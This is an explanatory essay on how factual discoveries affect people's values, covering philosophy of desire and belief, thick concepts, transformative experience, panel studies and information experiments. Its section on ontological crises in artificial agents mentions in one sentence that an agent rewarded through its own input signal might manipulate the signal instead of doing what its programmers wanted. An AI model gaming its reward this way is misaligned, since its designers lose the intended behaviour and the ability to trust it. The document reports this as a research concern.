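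Together, the two requirements imply that P(A° | A) = P(A°), which means that her credence that abolition would be good must not depend on whether it happens. She might meet this condition at first, but ordinary learning can break it. Suppose she gives A and A° a credence of 0.5 each and treats them as independent, so that each of the four combinations has a credence of 0.25. She then learns that A and A° are not both true. The three remaining combinations now have a credence of one third each, so her credence in A° is one third, but her credence in A° given A is zero. She should therefore want abolition to degree one third now, and to degree zero as soon as she learns that it has happened, which violates invariance. Lewis concluded that, except in trivial cases, the view "collapses into contradiction".

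A more obvious fault in the view is that it ignores how good things are. Suppose that the woman's credence in deterrence is 0.4, and that retaining the penalty would be good only if deterrence is real. Her credence that retaining it would be good is then 0.4, whether each execution prevents three murders or thirty. But the expected utility is +2 if it prevents three and +110 if it prevents thirty, and surely she should want it more if it prevents thirty. Broome (1991) argued in *Desire, belief and expectation* that both sides should accept a different thesis, that a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness. This thesis is consistent with decision theory and leaves open whether her numbers for goodness express beliefs or desires.

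Bradley and List reply to Lewis more directly. The troublesome news, that A and A° are not both true, combines a fact with a value. People who read a study of homicide rates learn nothing of that sort. Bradley and List therefore describe each possible world as a factual state paired with an evaluative state, such as a correct view about how bad executions are. They then suppose that a person's credence in each pair is her credence in the factual state multiplied by her credence in the evaluative state. Under this condition, learning a purely factual statement never changes her credence in a purely evaluative one. Lewis's two requirements can then hold together, given suitable restrictions on the statements involved.

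Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.9 that an execution is as bad as a murder. If she satisfies this condition, the study will lower her credence in deterrence from 0.6 to 0.27 and leave the 0.9 unchanged. She could regard her principles as beliefs, conditionalize on every study ever published, and still truthfully say that only her view of the facts had changed.

Bradley and List accept that facts and values may not always be separable like this. Where the two can't be separated, they think we shouldn't expect invariance, because it is no surprise if learning that something has happened changes how good a person thinks it is. So they think Lewis's argument fails either way. Lewis could insist that a fully described world already includes the facts about what is good, so no news could change its value. They answer that a person may also have preferences about what the standards of goodness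 should be, and that these can depend on the facts. A decathlete who is a good high jumper and a poor sprinter might prefer a standard of athleticism that favors jumping, until she learns that she is about to run a very fast 100 metres.

The multiplication rule is another assumption, and not everyone's beliefs satisfy it. Someone might think that if most witnesses to executions come away horrified, executions are probably worse than she had supposed. If a survey then showed that most witnesses were horrified, conditionalizing on that result would change her values along with her view of the facts.

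## When should a factual discovery change a person's values?

Someone who treats other people's horror at executions as evidence of how bad executions are will change her values in response to a survey. Most discoveries affect values less directly. A discovery can lead her to call an act cruel, show her the downsides of pursuing one of her goals, or reveal a conflict between her principles and her judgements about particular cases. It can also change what she wants by letting her experience something new, or show that one of her values refers to something that doesn't exist.

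People who think that ultimate values stay fixed usually say that a factual discovery changes only how a person applies them. This is true of the woman in the death penalty example, who judged executions by the same principle before and after she changed her mind about deterrence. The explanation fits some discoveries better than others.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Suppose the woman learns that the drug her state uses in executions leaves prisoners paralyzed but awake and in great pain, and she concludes that these executions are cruel. Her belief that the prisoners are in pain is factual, but her belief that the executions are cruel is harder to classify. Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because people use it both to describe and to evaluate. "Bad" is a thin concept because it conveys little about what the bad thing is like.

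Putnam argues that nobody can split a thick concept such as "cruel" into a description and an evaluation. A historian can write that a king's cruelties provoked a rebellion, which is a claim about what happened and why. But a parent who calls a child's teacher very cruel has already criticized him, and can't add that he is a very good teacher without explaining how he can be both.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare wanted to keep description and evaluation apart. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he treated reasoning about what to do as an argument with a principle as its major premise and the facts as its minor premise. He advised keeping value-words out of the facts, though he admitted that people could hardly avoid every word that might carry an evaluation. Hare seems to have favored splitting "cruel" into two components, roughly that an act causes deep suffering and that it is wrong.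 Someone can then accept that an act caused deep suffering but deny that it was wrong.

Putnam replies that "causes deep suffering" doesn't pick out the right acts. Before anesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim feels no obvious pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out a related argument by the philosopher John McDowell that an outsider who could not imagine sharing a community's moral outlook would be unable to predict which new cases its members would call cruel or lewd.

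Defenders of the two-component view can accept McDowell's point about outsiders. Stephan Burton suggested that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The meaning of the word doesn't specify which instances are bad. Someone who keeps a benefit instead of giving equal benefits to two other people might not be selfish, but might be if there were seven other people. On this view, an outsider who knew only the descriptive component couldn't predict how people would use the word, even though the word has two components.

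Hare also thought that people can use a thick word without making the judgement that usually goes with it. In one of his examples, a boy hits a classmate for spitting in his face. The teacher calls this rude, and the boy cheerfully agrees. Hare took this to show that the boy accepted the description without condemning the act. Putnam answers that the boy may think rudeness counts against an act but that his classmate deserved it. People find it worth saying that it is sometimes right to be rude, but not that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

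Hare's view does better with words whose morality the speaker rejects. Philippa Foot argued that an act that causes offense by showing a lack of respect must be rude, so a plain fact can imply a criticism. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same reasoning makes every overt sexual display lewd and therefore bad in some way. Many people accept that a display was overtly sexual and see nothing bad about it. Hare worried that if such evaluations were permanently attached to their descriptions, people could never criticize their own society's standards. The lecture *The Theological Frontier of Ethics* grants that people can criticize these standards but holds that they need reasons. If someone praised a man for running away in battle and could say only that they approved of such behavior, listeners would doubt that the speaker had any moral sense.

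Whichever side is right, learning about the drug need not change the woman's values. She was already against cruelty and has found another case of it. But suppose she has known about the pain for years and only now calls the executions cruel. She might say, "I realized that executions are cruel," as if she had discovered a fact, although none of her beliefs about the drug have changed. The British philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that people can always improve their understanding of a concept like cruelty. If the woman has done so, she is judging executions by a different standard, even though she still uses the word "cruel."

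### What an end costs

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people can't know what an end is worth until they know what it would take to achieve it and what would happen afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman who is walking to a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and a fall would injure her seriously. A hungry-looking bear is also on the other side. She decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all. Dewey thought it would be irrational to fix the end first and then consider only how to reach it.

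A decision theorist can reply that the woman never wanted to reach the lake regardless of what happened to her. She always assigned different utilities to "at the lake, unhurt" and "in the ditch with a broken leg", and she has learned which she is likely to get. Dewey accepted that deliberation has to stop somewhere, at "the brute act of holding something dear", and here she holds her own safety dear. But he thought she might question that value on another occasion, perhaps because of what happens when she acts on it.

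Dewey also denied that people bring fixed weights to a decision. A man who usually wants cheap, durable suits may give more weight to style when he buys one for job interviews, because he has to make a good impression, or less to durability, because he will wear it only once. His desire for a job easily explains these changes. Dewey thought that such deliberation can also make the man prize style more than he did before. If he came to like style for its own sake, his values would have changed, but the facts about interviews only give him a reason to wear a stylish suit.

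The philosopher Herbert Marcuse raised a more serious objection in a review of Dewey's *Theory of Valuation* (1939). Dewey called a desire reasonable if people had formed it by considering the conditions and resources that would determine whether they could satisfy it. Marcuse pointed out that the desires that produced fascism might pass this test. Dewey's answer was that people would surely revise their values if they learned that those values came from a small class's interest in keeping its privileges and restricted everyone else. Marcuse found this "not obvious at all", because fascism satisfied widespread desires for strong protection, for power over a helpless enemy and for relief from the burden of autonomy. Dewey was assuming that people already preferred freedom to its opposite.

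Learning that pursuing a goal causes harm gives people a reason to give up the goal only if they care about that harm. For example, a man who thinks murderers deserve to die, but who also cares about not executing innocent people, has a reason to give up the goal of executing murderers if he learns that innocent people are executed too.

### Principles and judgements that correct each other

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of logic by checking them against the inferences they accept, and inferences by checking them against the rules. When a rule conflicts with an inference, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep. Rawls applied this idea to ethics and called the result reflective equilibrium. People start with their considered judgements, such as that slavery is unjust, and look for principles that fit them. If a principle fits most of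 their judgements but conflicts with one, they may revise the principle or the judgement.

A factual discovery can start this process by drawing attention to a case that someone had not considered. In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) describes Clara, who takes honesty to mean not knowingly saying anything false and later extends it to other kinds of deception. Suppose she did so after learning that a colleague had sold a damaged car by telling the buyer only about its good points. Everything the colleague said was true, but Clara judged the sale dishonest and revised her principle to fit.

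Facts about how someone formed a judgement can matter too. Rawls excluded judgements that people make when they are frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. If a man learns that he began to favor harsh sentences in the week after a burglary, he has reason to trust that judgement less, and any principle he based on it loses some of its support.

Someone who thinks that ultimate values stay fixed could say that Clara always cared about not misleading people and had merely stated her principle badly. Ammann answers that this would be true only if Clara could not have developed her principle in any other way. She might also have decided that white lies are acceptable, or that people must go out of their way to correct a false impression. A child who hates violence could become a pacifist, or come to believe that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace.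 If the child could have become either, it is hard to see how one of these views was there from the start. A defender could still say that the child's fixed value was "pacifism if I have these experiences, and a strong state if I have those". But this only lists the two outcomes, like the conditional principle about executions and deterrence.

If moral principles are themselves beliefs, an argument can also lower a person's confidence in them. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.9 that the state should always do whatever saves the most innocent lives. A friend points out that this would require the state to frame and execute an innocent man if that were the only way to prevent a riot that would kill five people. His credence that the state should do this is only 0.1. But whenever one claim implies another, it can't be more probable than the claim it implies:

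If P implies V, then credence in P ≤ credence in V.

He must therefore become less confident in the principle, more confident that the state should frame the man, or both. If he settles on a confidence of 0.2 in each, he has largely abandoned his principle, though he has learned nothing new about the world. Conditionalization doesn't cover this kind of change, because the standard theory assumes that people already know everything their beliefs imply. The change is compatible with Cohen's thesis, because someone can be wrong to accept a principle even if it doesn't rest on any fact.

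### Experiences that change what people want

Reading about parenthood may not tell someone what it would be like to be a parent. In a 2014 book, the American philosopher L. A. Paul called an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it and also changes what they care about. Ammann's examples are becoming a parent, living in a completely unfamiliar culture and coming close to death. Paul also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say they would never go back, but they are judging their new lives by vampire standards.

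Such choices are difficult to put into a decision table. Suppose a woman without children currently gives her present life a utility of 10 and life with a child a utility of 4. If she had a child, she would give life without one a 5 and life with one a 12. Going by her present values, she should not have a child, yet she would later endorse having had one. In practice she can't be sure of these numbers, because she doesn't know what having a child would be like for her. Strohmaier and Messerli similarly ask which preferences a student should use to choose a course of studies when the student's preferred career may change during it. Paul suggests that people consider whether they want to discover what the new life, and their new preferences, would be like.

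A defender of fixed values could say that the new parent always wanted a fulfilling life and has discovered another source of fulfillment. This reply works well for simple tastes, since someone who tries a strange fruit and loves it already wanted to eat things she enjoyed. Ammann considers the harder case of Garry, who learns to love poetry. The defender could say that Garry's real value was always pleasure and that poetry is just an effective way to get it. But saying that Garry seeks pleasure doesn't help anyone predict whether he will also take to jazz. The reply seems even weaker for parents, who often give up a great deal of pleasure for their children.

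People sometimes set out to change their own values. The American philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. Garry, for example, may start reading poetry with only a vague sense of what is good about it, hoping to learn to appreciate it properly. He has a reason for trying to change, but he won't fully understand it until he has succeeded.

An experience can also change someone's values without showing that the old ones were wrong. The new parent was not mistaken to enjoy her earlier life. Suppose the woman in the death penalty example supported executions and then watched one. She may have learned that executions are more painful than she thought, which would change her factual beliefs. But if she had known exactly what would happen and still came away opposed to every execution, however many murders it would prevent, her values changed. She would then need to decide whether the experience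 had helped her understand executions better or had only upset her.

### When the thing a person values does not exist

Aristotle thought that natural things develop toward a fixed end, as an acorn does toward a full-grown oak. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey pointed out that the belief in a fixed end for human beings was once a special case of this general view of nature, and fitted what was then considered science. Someone today whose principle is "fulfill the purpose that nature gave you" has a problem if nature gives nobody a purpose. So does someone who thinks people should obey their natural superiors, if there is no natural hierarchy, or someone who lives to save souls, if there are no souls.

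Giving up a factual belief can remove a person's reason for a value, or it can leave them unable to say what acting on that value would involve. On the Christian view in *The Theological Frontier of Ethics*, human beings have unconditional value because God created and loves them. Someone who stops believing in God loses this reason for protecting people but still knows what protecting them involves. But if a person who wants to save souls stops believing that souls exist, they no longer know what would count as saving one.

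*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) explains that artificial agents could face the same problem. For example, programmers might build an agent that models the world with classical physics and give it the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its model with a quantum one that may not refer to atoms. It can't evaluate any state in the new model until it has translated its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an ontology, in philosophy, is an account of what exists.

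He proposes matching each state in the new model with the state in the old model that behaves most like it, and giving it the old state's value. If U is the old utility function and φ maps new states to old ones, the new utility function is U ∘ φ, which means "apply φ, then U". When a new state resembles several old ones, φ assigns a probability to each, and the new state's value is the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities.

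One can judge a map by translating a state from the new model into the old one, using the old model to predict what an action would do, and translating the result back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. A computer searches for the pair of maps, one in each direction, with the smallest total error.

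de Blanc tested this on an agent whose model is a corridor with four places in a row. The agent can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The corridor then turns out to have five places. The table gives the best map from ten runs, with small errors rounded away. The last column shows what the same map would imply if the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left.

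| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But for the other goal, the middle place would be worth half as much as the second place, although nobody chose that value. The method also becomes impractical for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these don't change when the model does. But the agent might then manipulate the signal instead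 of doing what the programmers wanted.

Humans face ontological crises too, and de Blanc thought researchers should find out how people resolve them. Someone might believe that souls think, feel and survive death, and later conclude that brains do the thinking and feeling and that nothing survives death. If she valued souls because they think and feel, she can go on protecting creatures that do. Her underlying value stays the same, just as people still wanted warm rooms after physicists stopped believing that heat was an invisible fluid. But if she valued souls because they were immortal, nothing in her new view can take their place.

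She may never have asked herself which of these mattered, because she thought the same thing did both. If so, her old value doesn't determine what she should care about now. She could use a map like de Blanc's to find what behaves most like a soul, but not to learn which features of a soul were worth caring about. Whatever she decides will add something to her old value.

### Which of these discoveries change a value

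| Discovery | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Executions cause great pain | She applies her opposition to cruelty to a new case |
| An end costs more than she thought | She gives up the end because of something else she values |
| A principle implies something she finds unacceptable | Her values change if she gives up the principle |
| What it is like to be a parent | Her values often change |
| There are no souls | Her values change unless she already knew what mattered about souls |

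Discoveries differ in how much reason they give a person to change her values. If she finds that one of her principles has an unacceptable implication, she has reason to revise something, but she still has to choose between the principle and her judgement about the case. Becoming a parent may change her values without giving her any reason to think the old ones were wrong. If she learns that there are no souls, she can't go on trying to save them, but that fact alone doesn't determine what she should do instead.

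Defenders of fixed values can point out that people always rely on some other standard when they revise a value. The walker relied on her concern for her own safety, and the man who rethought his principle relied on the rule that his beliefs should be consistent. Laudan found the same pattern in science, where researchers hold some theories, methods or aims fixed while they revise others. This shows that people need to hold something fixed during each change, but not that any single value stays fixed through all of them.

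## Do people's values stay put when their factual beliefs change?

Philosophers can describe how a discovery might change someone's values, but finding out how often this happens takes observation. Researchers have used two main methods. In panel studies, they ask the same people about their values or opinions repeatedly over several years. In information experiments, they tell a randomly chosen half of the participants a true fact and measure what changes.

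### How stable are personal values?

Many panel researchers use questionnaires based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treated values as broad goals that people pursue in many situations. He originally listed ten: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. In his first questionnaire, people rate 57 value terms from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), as Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues explain in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* Some people find this too abstract, so Schwartz and his colleagues later wrote short portraits of imaginary people, and participants rate how much each one resembles them. One portrait describes a woman who wants to be very successful and hopes that others will notice her achievements.

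People tend to call almost every value important, so researchers often measure how important each value is to a person compared with their other values. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) showed Australians sets of five values and asked them to choose the most and least important in each set.

These values are much broader than the principles in the death penalty example. Two people who both put security first could still disagree about whether the state should execute murderers. A panel study can therefore show that someone has kept her general priorities, but not that she has kept a particular principle.

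Researchers usually report rank-order stability, which is the correlation between people's scores for the same value on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if earlier positions don't predict later ones. With a correlation of 0.5, people who start well above the average typically end up about half as far above it. The correlation would still be 1 if everyone's score for security rose by the same amount.

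Over short periods, people's values correlate fairly highly with their values at the start. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite earlier studies that found an average correlation of 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed a Dutch sample from 2008 to 2020.

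| Study | Participants | Age | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues | 2,875 Australians | 54 on average | 2 years | 0.55 on average |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | 242 German peace activists and sympathizers | 28 on average at the start | 3.5 years | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people | 16 to 84 at the start | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 on average |
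| Leijen and colleagues | The same people | The same | 12 years | 0.44 on average |

Much of the movement in people's values between the Dutch surveys seems to have been temporary. The correlation after a year or two was 0.53, which may look low for something as basic as a person's values. If all of the movement had been lasting change, and each person's new score had depended only on their previous one, the correlation over the six intervals between 2008 and 2020 would have been about 0.53 to the sixth power, or 0.02. The actual figure was 0.44. People must have moved away from their usual answers and then returned to them, perhaps because of a passing mood or a careless choice.

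### Values do change in adulthood

Rank-order stability doesn't show whether a whole group is changing in the same direction. Smallenbroek and colleagues found that the German activists' values changed between about ages 28 and 46. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average importance of conservation, which combines security, conformity and tradition, rose from 4.67 to 5.16. Self-transcendence, which combines universalism and benevolence, rose from 6.19 to 6.41. In a representative German panel, power and achievement became less important with age. In both panels, all the main groups of values changed up to about age 40.

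Leijen and colleagues found most of the change in the youngest generation, the Millennials, who came to value benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security more, and stimulation and power less. They also compared how each person ranked nine values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation between a person's two rankings was 0.48 for Millennials and 0.64 for Baby Boomers.

An earlier study of a Dutch panel included only people who had taken part from start to finish, and they may be unusual. Smallenbroek and Stanciu therefore used a much larger sample from the same panel, 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, including people who had missed some surveys. They found that values changed faster in younger adults but kept changing until late adulthood. This is evidence against the old assumption that people's values are settled by about 25.

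None of this shows whether factual discoveries caused the changes. A thirty-year-old man who has come to care more about security may have read about burglaries in his area, or he may have become a father. The researchers would have needed to track his beliefs about crime along with his values to tell the difference.

### The most important values are the most stable

Values that matter a lot to a person are much more stable than values that don't, a difference that average correlations don't show. Lake and colleagues used quantile correlations, which estimate how closely two sets of scores are related at different points in their range. For the value of having power through wealth, the correlation over two years was 0.57 overall, but 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. Stability rose with importance for 17 of the 20 values they measured.

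The exceptions included caring for others and being dependable. Lake and colleagues suggest that social pressure leads people to live by these values regardless of how important they personally find them. They think that acting on any of the other values strengthens it and makes it harder to change.

Lake and colleagues usually found that stability declined steadily from people's most important values to their least important. They thought that if people were just answering more consistently about things that matter to them, a few top values would have been highly stable and all the rest similarly unstable. A more serious limitation is that fewer than four in ten of the people who completed the first survey were in the final sample, and those who stayed were older than those who left.

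If the pattern holds more widely, people who say they have kept a value are more likely to be right if it has long been important to them than if it never mattered much. The woman in the death penalty example is probably right that she still cares about innocent lives if this has long been one of her most important values.

### Do changes of mind last?

A person's values may be stable while their opinions on particular questions change. But someone who answers a question differently in 2006 and 2008 may have changed her mind, or may only have given an unusual answer on one of the two days. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test to distinguish these possibilities, which needs three interviews.

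They compared two accounts of how people answer. In the active updating model, a person who changes her answer keeps the new one until something else changes it. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed tendency to answer in a certain way, and although her answers vary, she tends to return to it. The test predicts the third answer, y₃, from the first two:

Expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

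Here α and β are constants that adjust for the average answer and for how well the earlier answers predict the later one. The important number is φ, the weight on the second answer relative to the first. If people update, φ is close to 1 because the second answer is more recent and so predicts the later one better. If they have settled dispositions, φ is about 0.5 because both earlier answers reflect the same tendency equally well.

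Suppose a man rates his support for a policy as 2 out of 7 in the first interview and 6 in the second. For simplicity, let α be 0 and β be 1. The updating model predicts that he will answer 6 again, while the settled dispositions model predicts 4, halfway between his two answers.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behavior in the General Social Survey, a large US survey, using panels from 2006 to 2014. They found no sign of updating for about 40% of the questions and only weak signs for most of the others. Some questions about gay rights were exceptions, and people's attitudes on that subject did seem to be changing at the time.

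Vaisey and Kiley (2021) then used a different method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, fitting both models to all three of each respondent's answers. They analyzed each question separately in each of three panels, which gave 536 cases. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in all three panels for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun result is reassuring about the method, since someone who buys a gun normally still has it at the next interview.

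Some people may have changed their minds despite these results. The method can't estimate how many did, so a few lasting reversals could go unnoticed among hundreds of people who returned to their old answers. Each panel also lasted only about four years. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six much longer panels and found that people do make lasting changes as they go through life, partly depending on their earlier experiences, but that these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

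So a friend whose answer differs from last year's will often go back to the old one. The woman is probably less typical, because she can say what she used to believe about deterrence and what changed her mind. A survey respondent who ticks a different box may not remember the previous answer.

### Are values more stable than factual beliefs?

People who say "same principles, new facts" often assume that values are harder to change than factual beliefs. None of these panel studies tests this directly. For a fair test, researchers would have to track values and factual beliefs in the same people over the same period, and correct for how accurately they measured each.

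The correction can make a large difference. Suppose that values and factual beliefs are in fact equally stable, with a true correlation of 0.9 over two years. A researcher measures each value with several questions and each belief with only one. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, and here it is 0.8 for the values and 0.5 for the beliefs. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation that the researcher observes is the true correlation multiplied by the reliability:

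- Values: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- Factual beliefs: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

The values would look much more stable only because the researcher measured them better. Vaisey and Kiley allow for measurement error, but they group their questions by subject, such as civil liberties or gender, and don't compare values with factual beliefs.

### What happens when people learn a fact

Panel researchers have to wait for people to change their minds, and usually can't tell why they did. In an information experiment, researchers supply the reason themselves. They randomly divide people into two groups and tell only one group a true fact. Because the division is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so the researchers can attribute a clear difference in their later answers to the fact.

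Researchers should measure the belief as well as the stance, because a participant whose stance doesn't change may have accepted the fact but kept her stance, or may never have accepted the fact.

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva gave Americans information about income inequality and taxes. This greatly changed their views about inequality but only slightly changed which taxes and benefits they supported. The estate tax was an exception, with support more than doubling when people were told how few estates pay it. Perhaps many had opposed the tax because they thought families like their own would have to pay it. If so, they changed their stance because they gave up a belief it had depended on.

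Many Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in the United States. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin gave people the correct figure in seven survey experiments over eleven years (*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, 2019). The participants lowered their estimates but hardly changed their attitudes to immigration. The researchers suggested that people may overestimate the number of immigrants because they dislike immigration, rather than the other way around.

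During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood showed people journalists' fact-checks of misleading claims by Donald Trump. Even his supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but the fact-checks had no measurable effect on what people thought of him. His supporters could, without contradiction, accept that he had made a false claim about, say, crime and still want him to win because of his position on taxes or judges.

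### Telling people whether a policy works

The woman learned that a policy didn't achieve its purpose, which is different from learning how large a problem is or whether a politician told the truth. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) combines the results of 36 experiments. Researchers told some participants that a policy works, or that it fails or does harm, and then measured support for it. Most of the policies concerned health or the environment, and most of the experiments took place in the United States.

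| | Evidence that the policy works | Evidence that it fails or does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30,858 | 5,078 |
| Change in support, in standard deviations | +0.11 | −0.14 |
| Equivalent change if support starts at 50% | To 54% | To 44% |
| Change without the studies at high risk of bias | +0.12 | −0.08, not statistically significant |

On average, people moved in the direction of the evidence, but not far. The estimate for bad news is much less certain than for good news. Reynolds and colleagues judged seven of the ten results on bad news to be at high risk of bias, and the other three are too few to show whether bad news has any effect. They note that this rating may be harsh, because all the studies were randomized and the most common fault was a failure to check how reliable the questions about support were.

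The average effect can be small even if a few people reverse their stance completely. If support rises from 50% to 54%, four people in every hundred may have become supporters while everyone else stayed put, or fourteen may have become supporters while ten stopped. The averages don't show who changed or how many people did. Most of the studies measured support on a scale, so the percentages are conversions from those scores.

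Few of the experiments tested whether people changed their stance because their factual belief had changed. Reynolds and two colleagues did in three earlier studies, telling people that a tax on confectionery would reduce childhood obesity or make it less unequal. This didn't always increase support for the tax. When it did, it was mainly because people believed more strongly that the tax would reduce obesity, which fits the woman's decision table.

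Most experimenters measure opinions within minutes, which doesn't show whether the effects last. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby asked people to read opinion articles and questioned them again later. The articles moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and an effect remained after a month. People therefore don't always return immediately to their old answers, but this doesn't contradict Vaisey and Kiley, whose interviews were about two years apart. The articles also argued about what ought to be done, so readers may have changed more than their factual beliefs.

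### What it means when a stance doesn't change

Many participants accept a fact and keep their stance. Evidence may still matter to them, because an unchanged stance has several possible explanations. Suppose four people want less immigration, and all of them learn that their country has half as many immigrants as they thought.

- Ana thinks that a country should admit only people who are fleeing persecution. Her stance rests on a principle that doesn't depend on the number of immigrants.
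- Ben thinks that immigration lowers wages in his trade. His stance does depend on a factual belief, but not on the one that the researcher corrected.
- Carla thinks that immigration puts too much pressure on housing. She is now less sure that it does, but still sure enough to want less of it.
- David had always said that there were simply too many immigrants. After hearing the correct figure, he says that the real problem is crime, which he had never mentioned before.

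Only David seems to be resisting the evidence, and he may be engaging in motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to keep a conclusion they like. But if the experimenter asks the four only whether they want more or less immigration, each will give the same answer before and after seeing the evidence.

Carla is like the death penalty supporter who was so sure it deters crime that a single study didn't reverse her stance. An experimenter might notice the difference by measuring the strength of her support, but not by asking only which side she was on.

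Researchers can tell these explanations apart more easily if they choose a fact that people's views are likely to depend on. Support for a policy often depends on whether people think it works, so if they accept evidence that it fails and still support it just as much, their support probably rests on something else. Their reaction to learning the number of immigrants is harder to interpret, because few people may ever have based their views on that number.

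A changed stance can be ambiguous too. Someone who is told in an experiment how few estates pay the estate tax may come to support it because she now thinks it won't affect her family. Or she may already have known roughly how few pay it, and the experiment led her to think about the very rich for the first time. Her view of the facts would then be unchanged, and Dietrich and List would say that a different consideration had become salient to her.

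### Do economists disagree about facts or values?

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that disagreements about economic policy come mostly from different predictions about what the policies would do, rather than from different values. For example, he thought that supporters and opponents of a minimum wage both want workers to earn a decent living, but disagree about whether a minimum wage would help. If he was right, better evidence could settle most disputes about economic policy, just as evidence about deterrence could have settled the woman's dispute with an opponent who shared her principle.

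Economists are good people to test this on, because they know the relevant research and can put numbers on their predictions. In the summer of 1996, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, surveyed specialists at 40 leading American universities. They received replies from 65 labor economists, who study jobs and wages, and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending. The economists answered three main kinds of questions:

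- **Stances.** They marked how strongly they favored or opposed policy proposals in their field. There were 13 across the two surveys, including a higher minimum wage and a higher gasoline tax.
- **Estimates.** They gave their best estimates of economic quantities, such as how much teenage employment would change if the minimum wage rose by 10%.
- **Values.** They answered four questions about income redistribution, equity and efficiency, and individual and social responsibility.

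The economists disagreed widely about policy. The gasoline tax was the only proposal on which at least three quarters of them took the same side. Their stances were more closely related to their values than to their estimates. The median correlation between values and stances, ignoring sign, was 0.53 for labor economists and 0.35 for public economists. Between estimates and stances, it was only 0.18 and 0.13. These last two correlations were hardly any higher when Fuchs and colleagues looked only at estimates that should matter to the policy.

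Fuchs and colleagues' results for the minimum wage count directly against Friedman's example. Economists' estimates of how many teenagers would lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose barely predicted their stance on raising it. Estimates mattered a good deal more for some other proposals. The table shows how much of the variation in economists' stances Fuchs and colleagues could account for statistically.

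| Proposal | Using values alone | Using estimates alone | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 51% | 3% | 51% |
| End a federal affirmative action program | 28% | 20% | 36% |
| Expand tax-favored retirement accounts | 19% | 18% | 31% |
| Rely more on states to fund schools | 11% | 24% | 27% |

On school funding, economists' estimates of the effect on test scores predicted their stance better than their values did. That looks like the kind of dispute Friedman had in mind. So his claim seems to hold for some policies and not others, and in this survey values were usually more strongly related to economists' stances.

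### Were the "values" really values?

The main difficulty with this conclusion is that the questions about values were partly about policy. One was whether the federal government should do more or less to redistribute income than it was doing at the time. An economist might answer "less" because of a factual belief, such as that redistribution does a lot of damage to the economy. Fuchs and colleagues accepted in a footnote to an earlier version of their paper, *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997), that their "values" could also be described as general policy preferences.

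Their survey contains a version of Sen's test. They asked the same question again, but told the economists to assume that redistribution would not distort people's economic choices. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average answer moved about 12 points toward more redistribution among labor economists and about 16 among public economists. So for many of them, the first answer was not a basic value judgement, because it depended partly on how much they thought redistribution would distort those choices.

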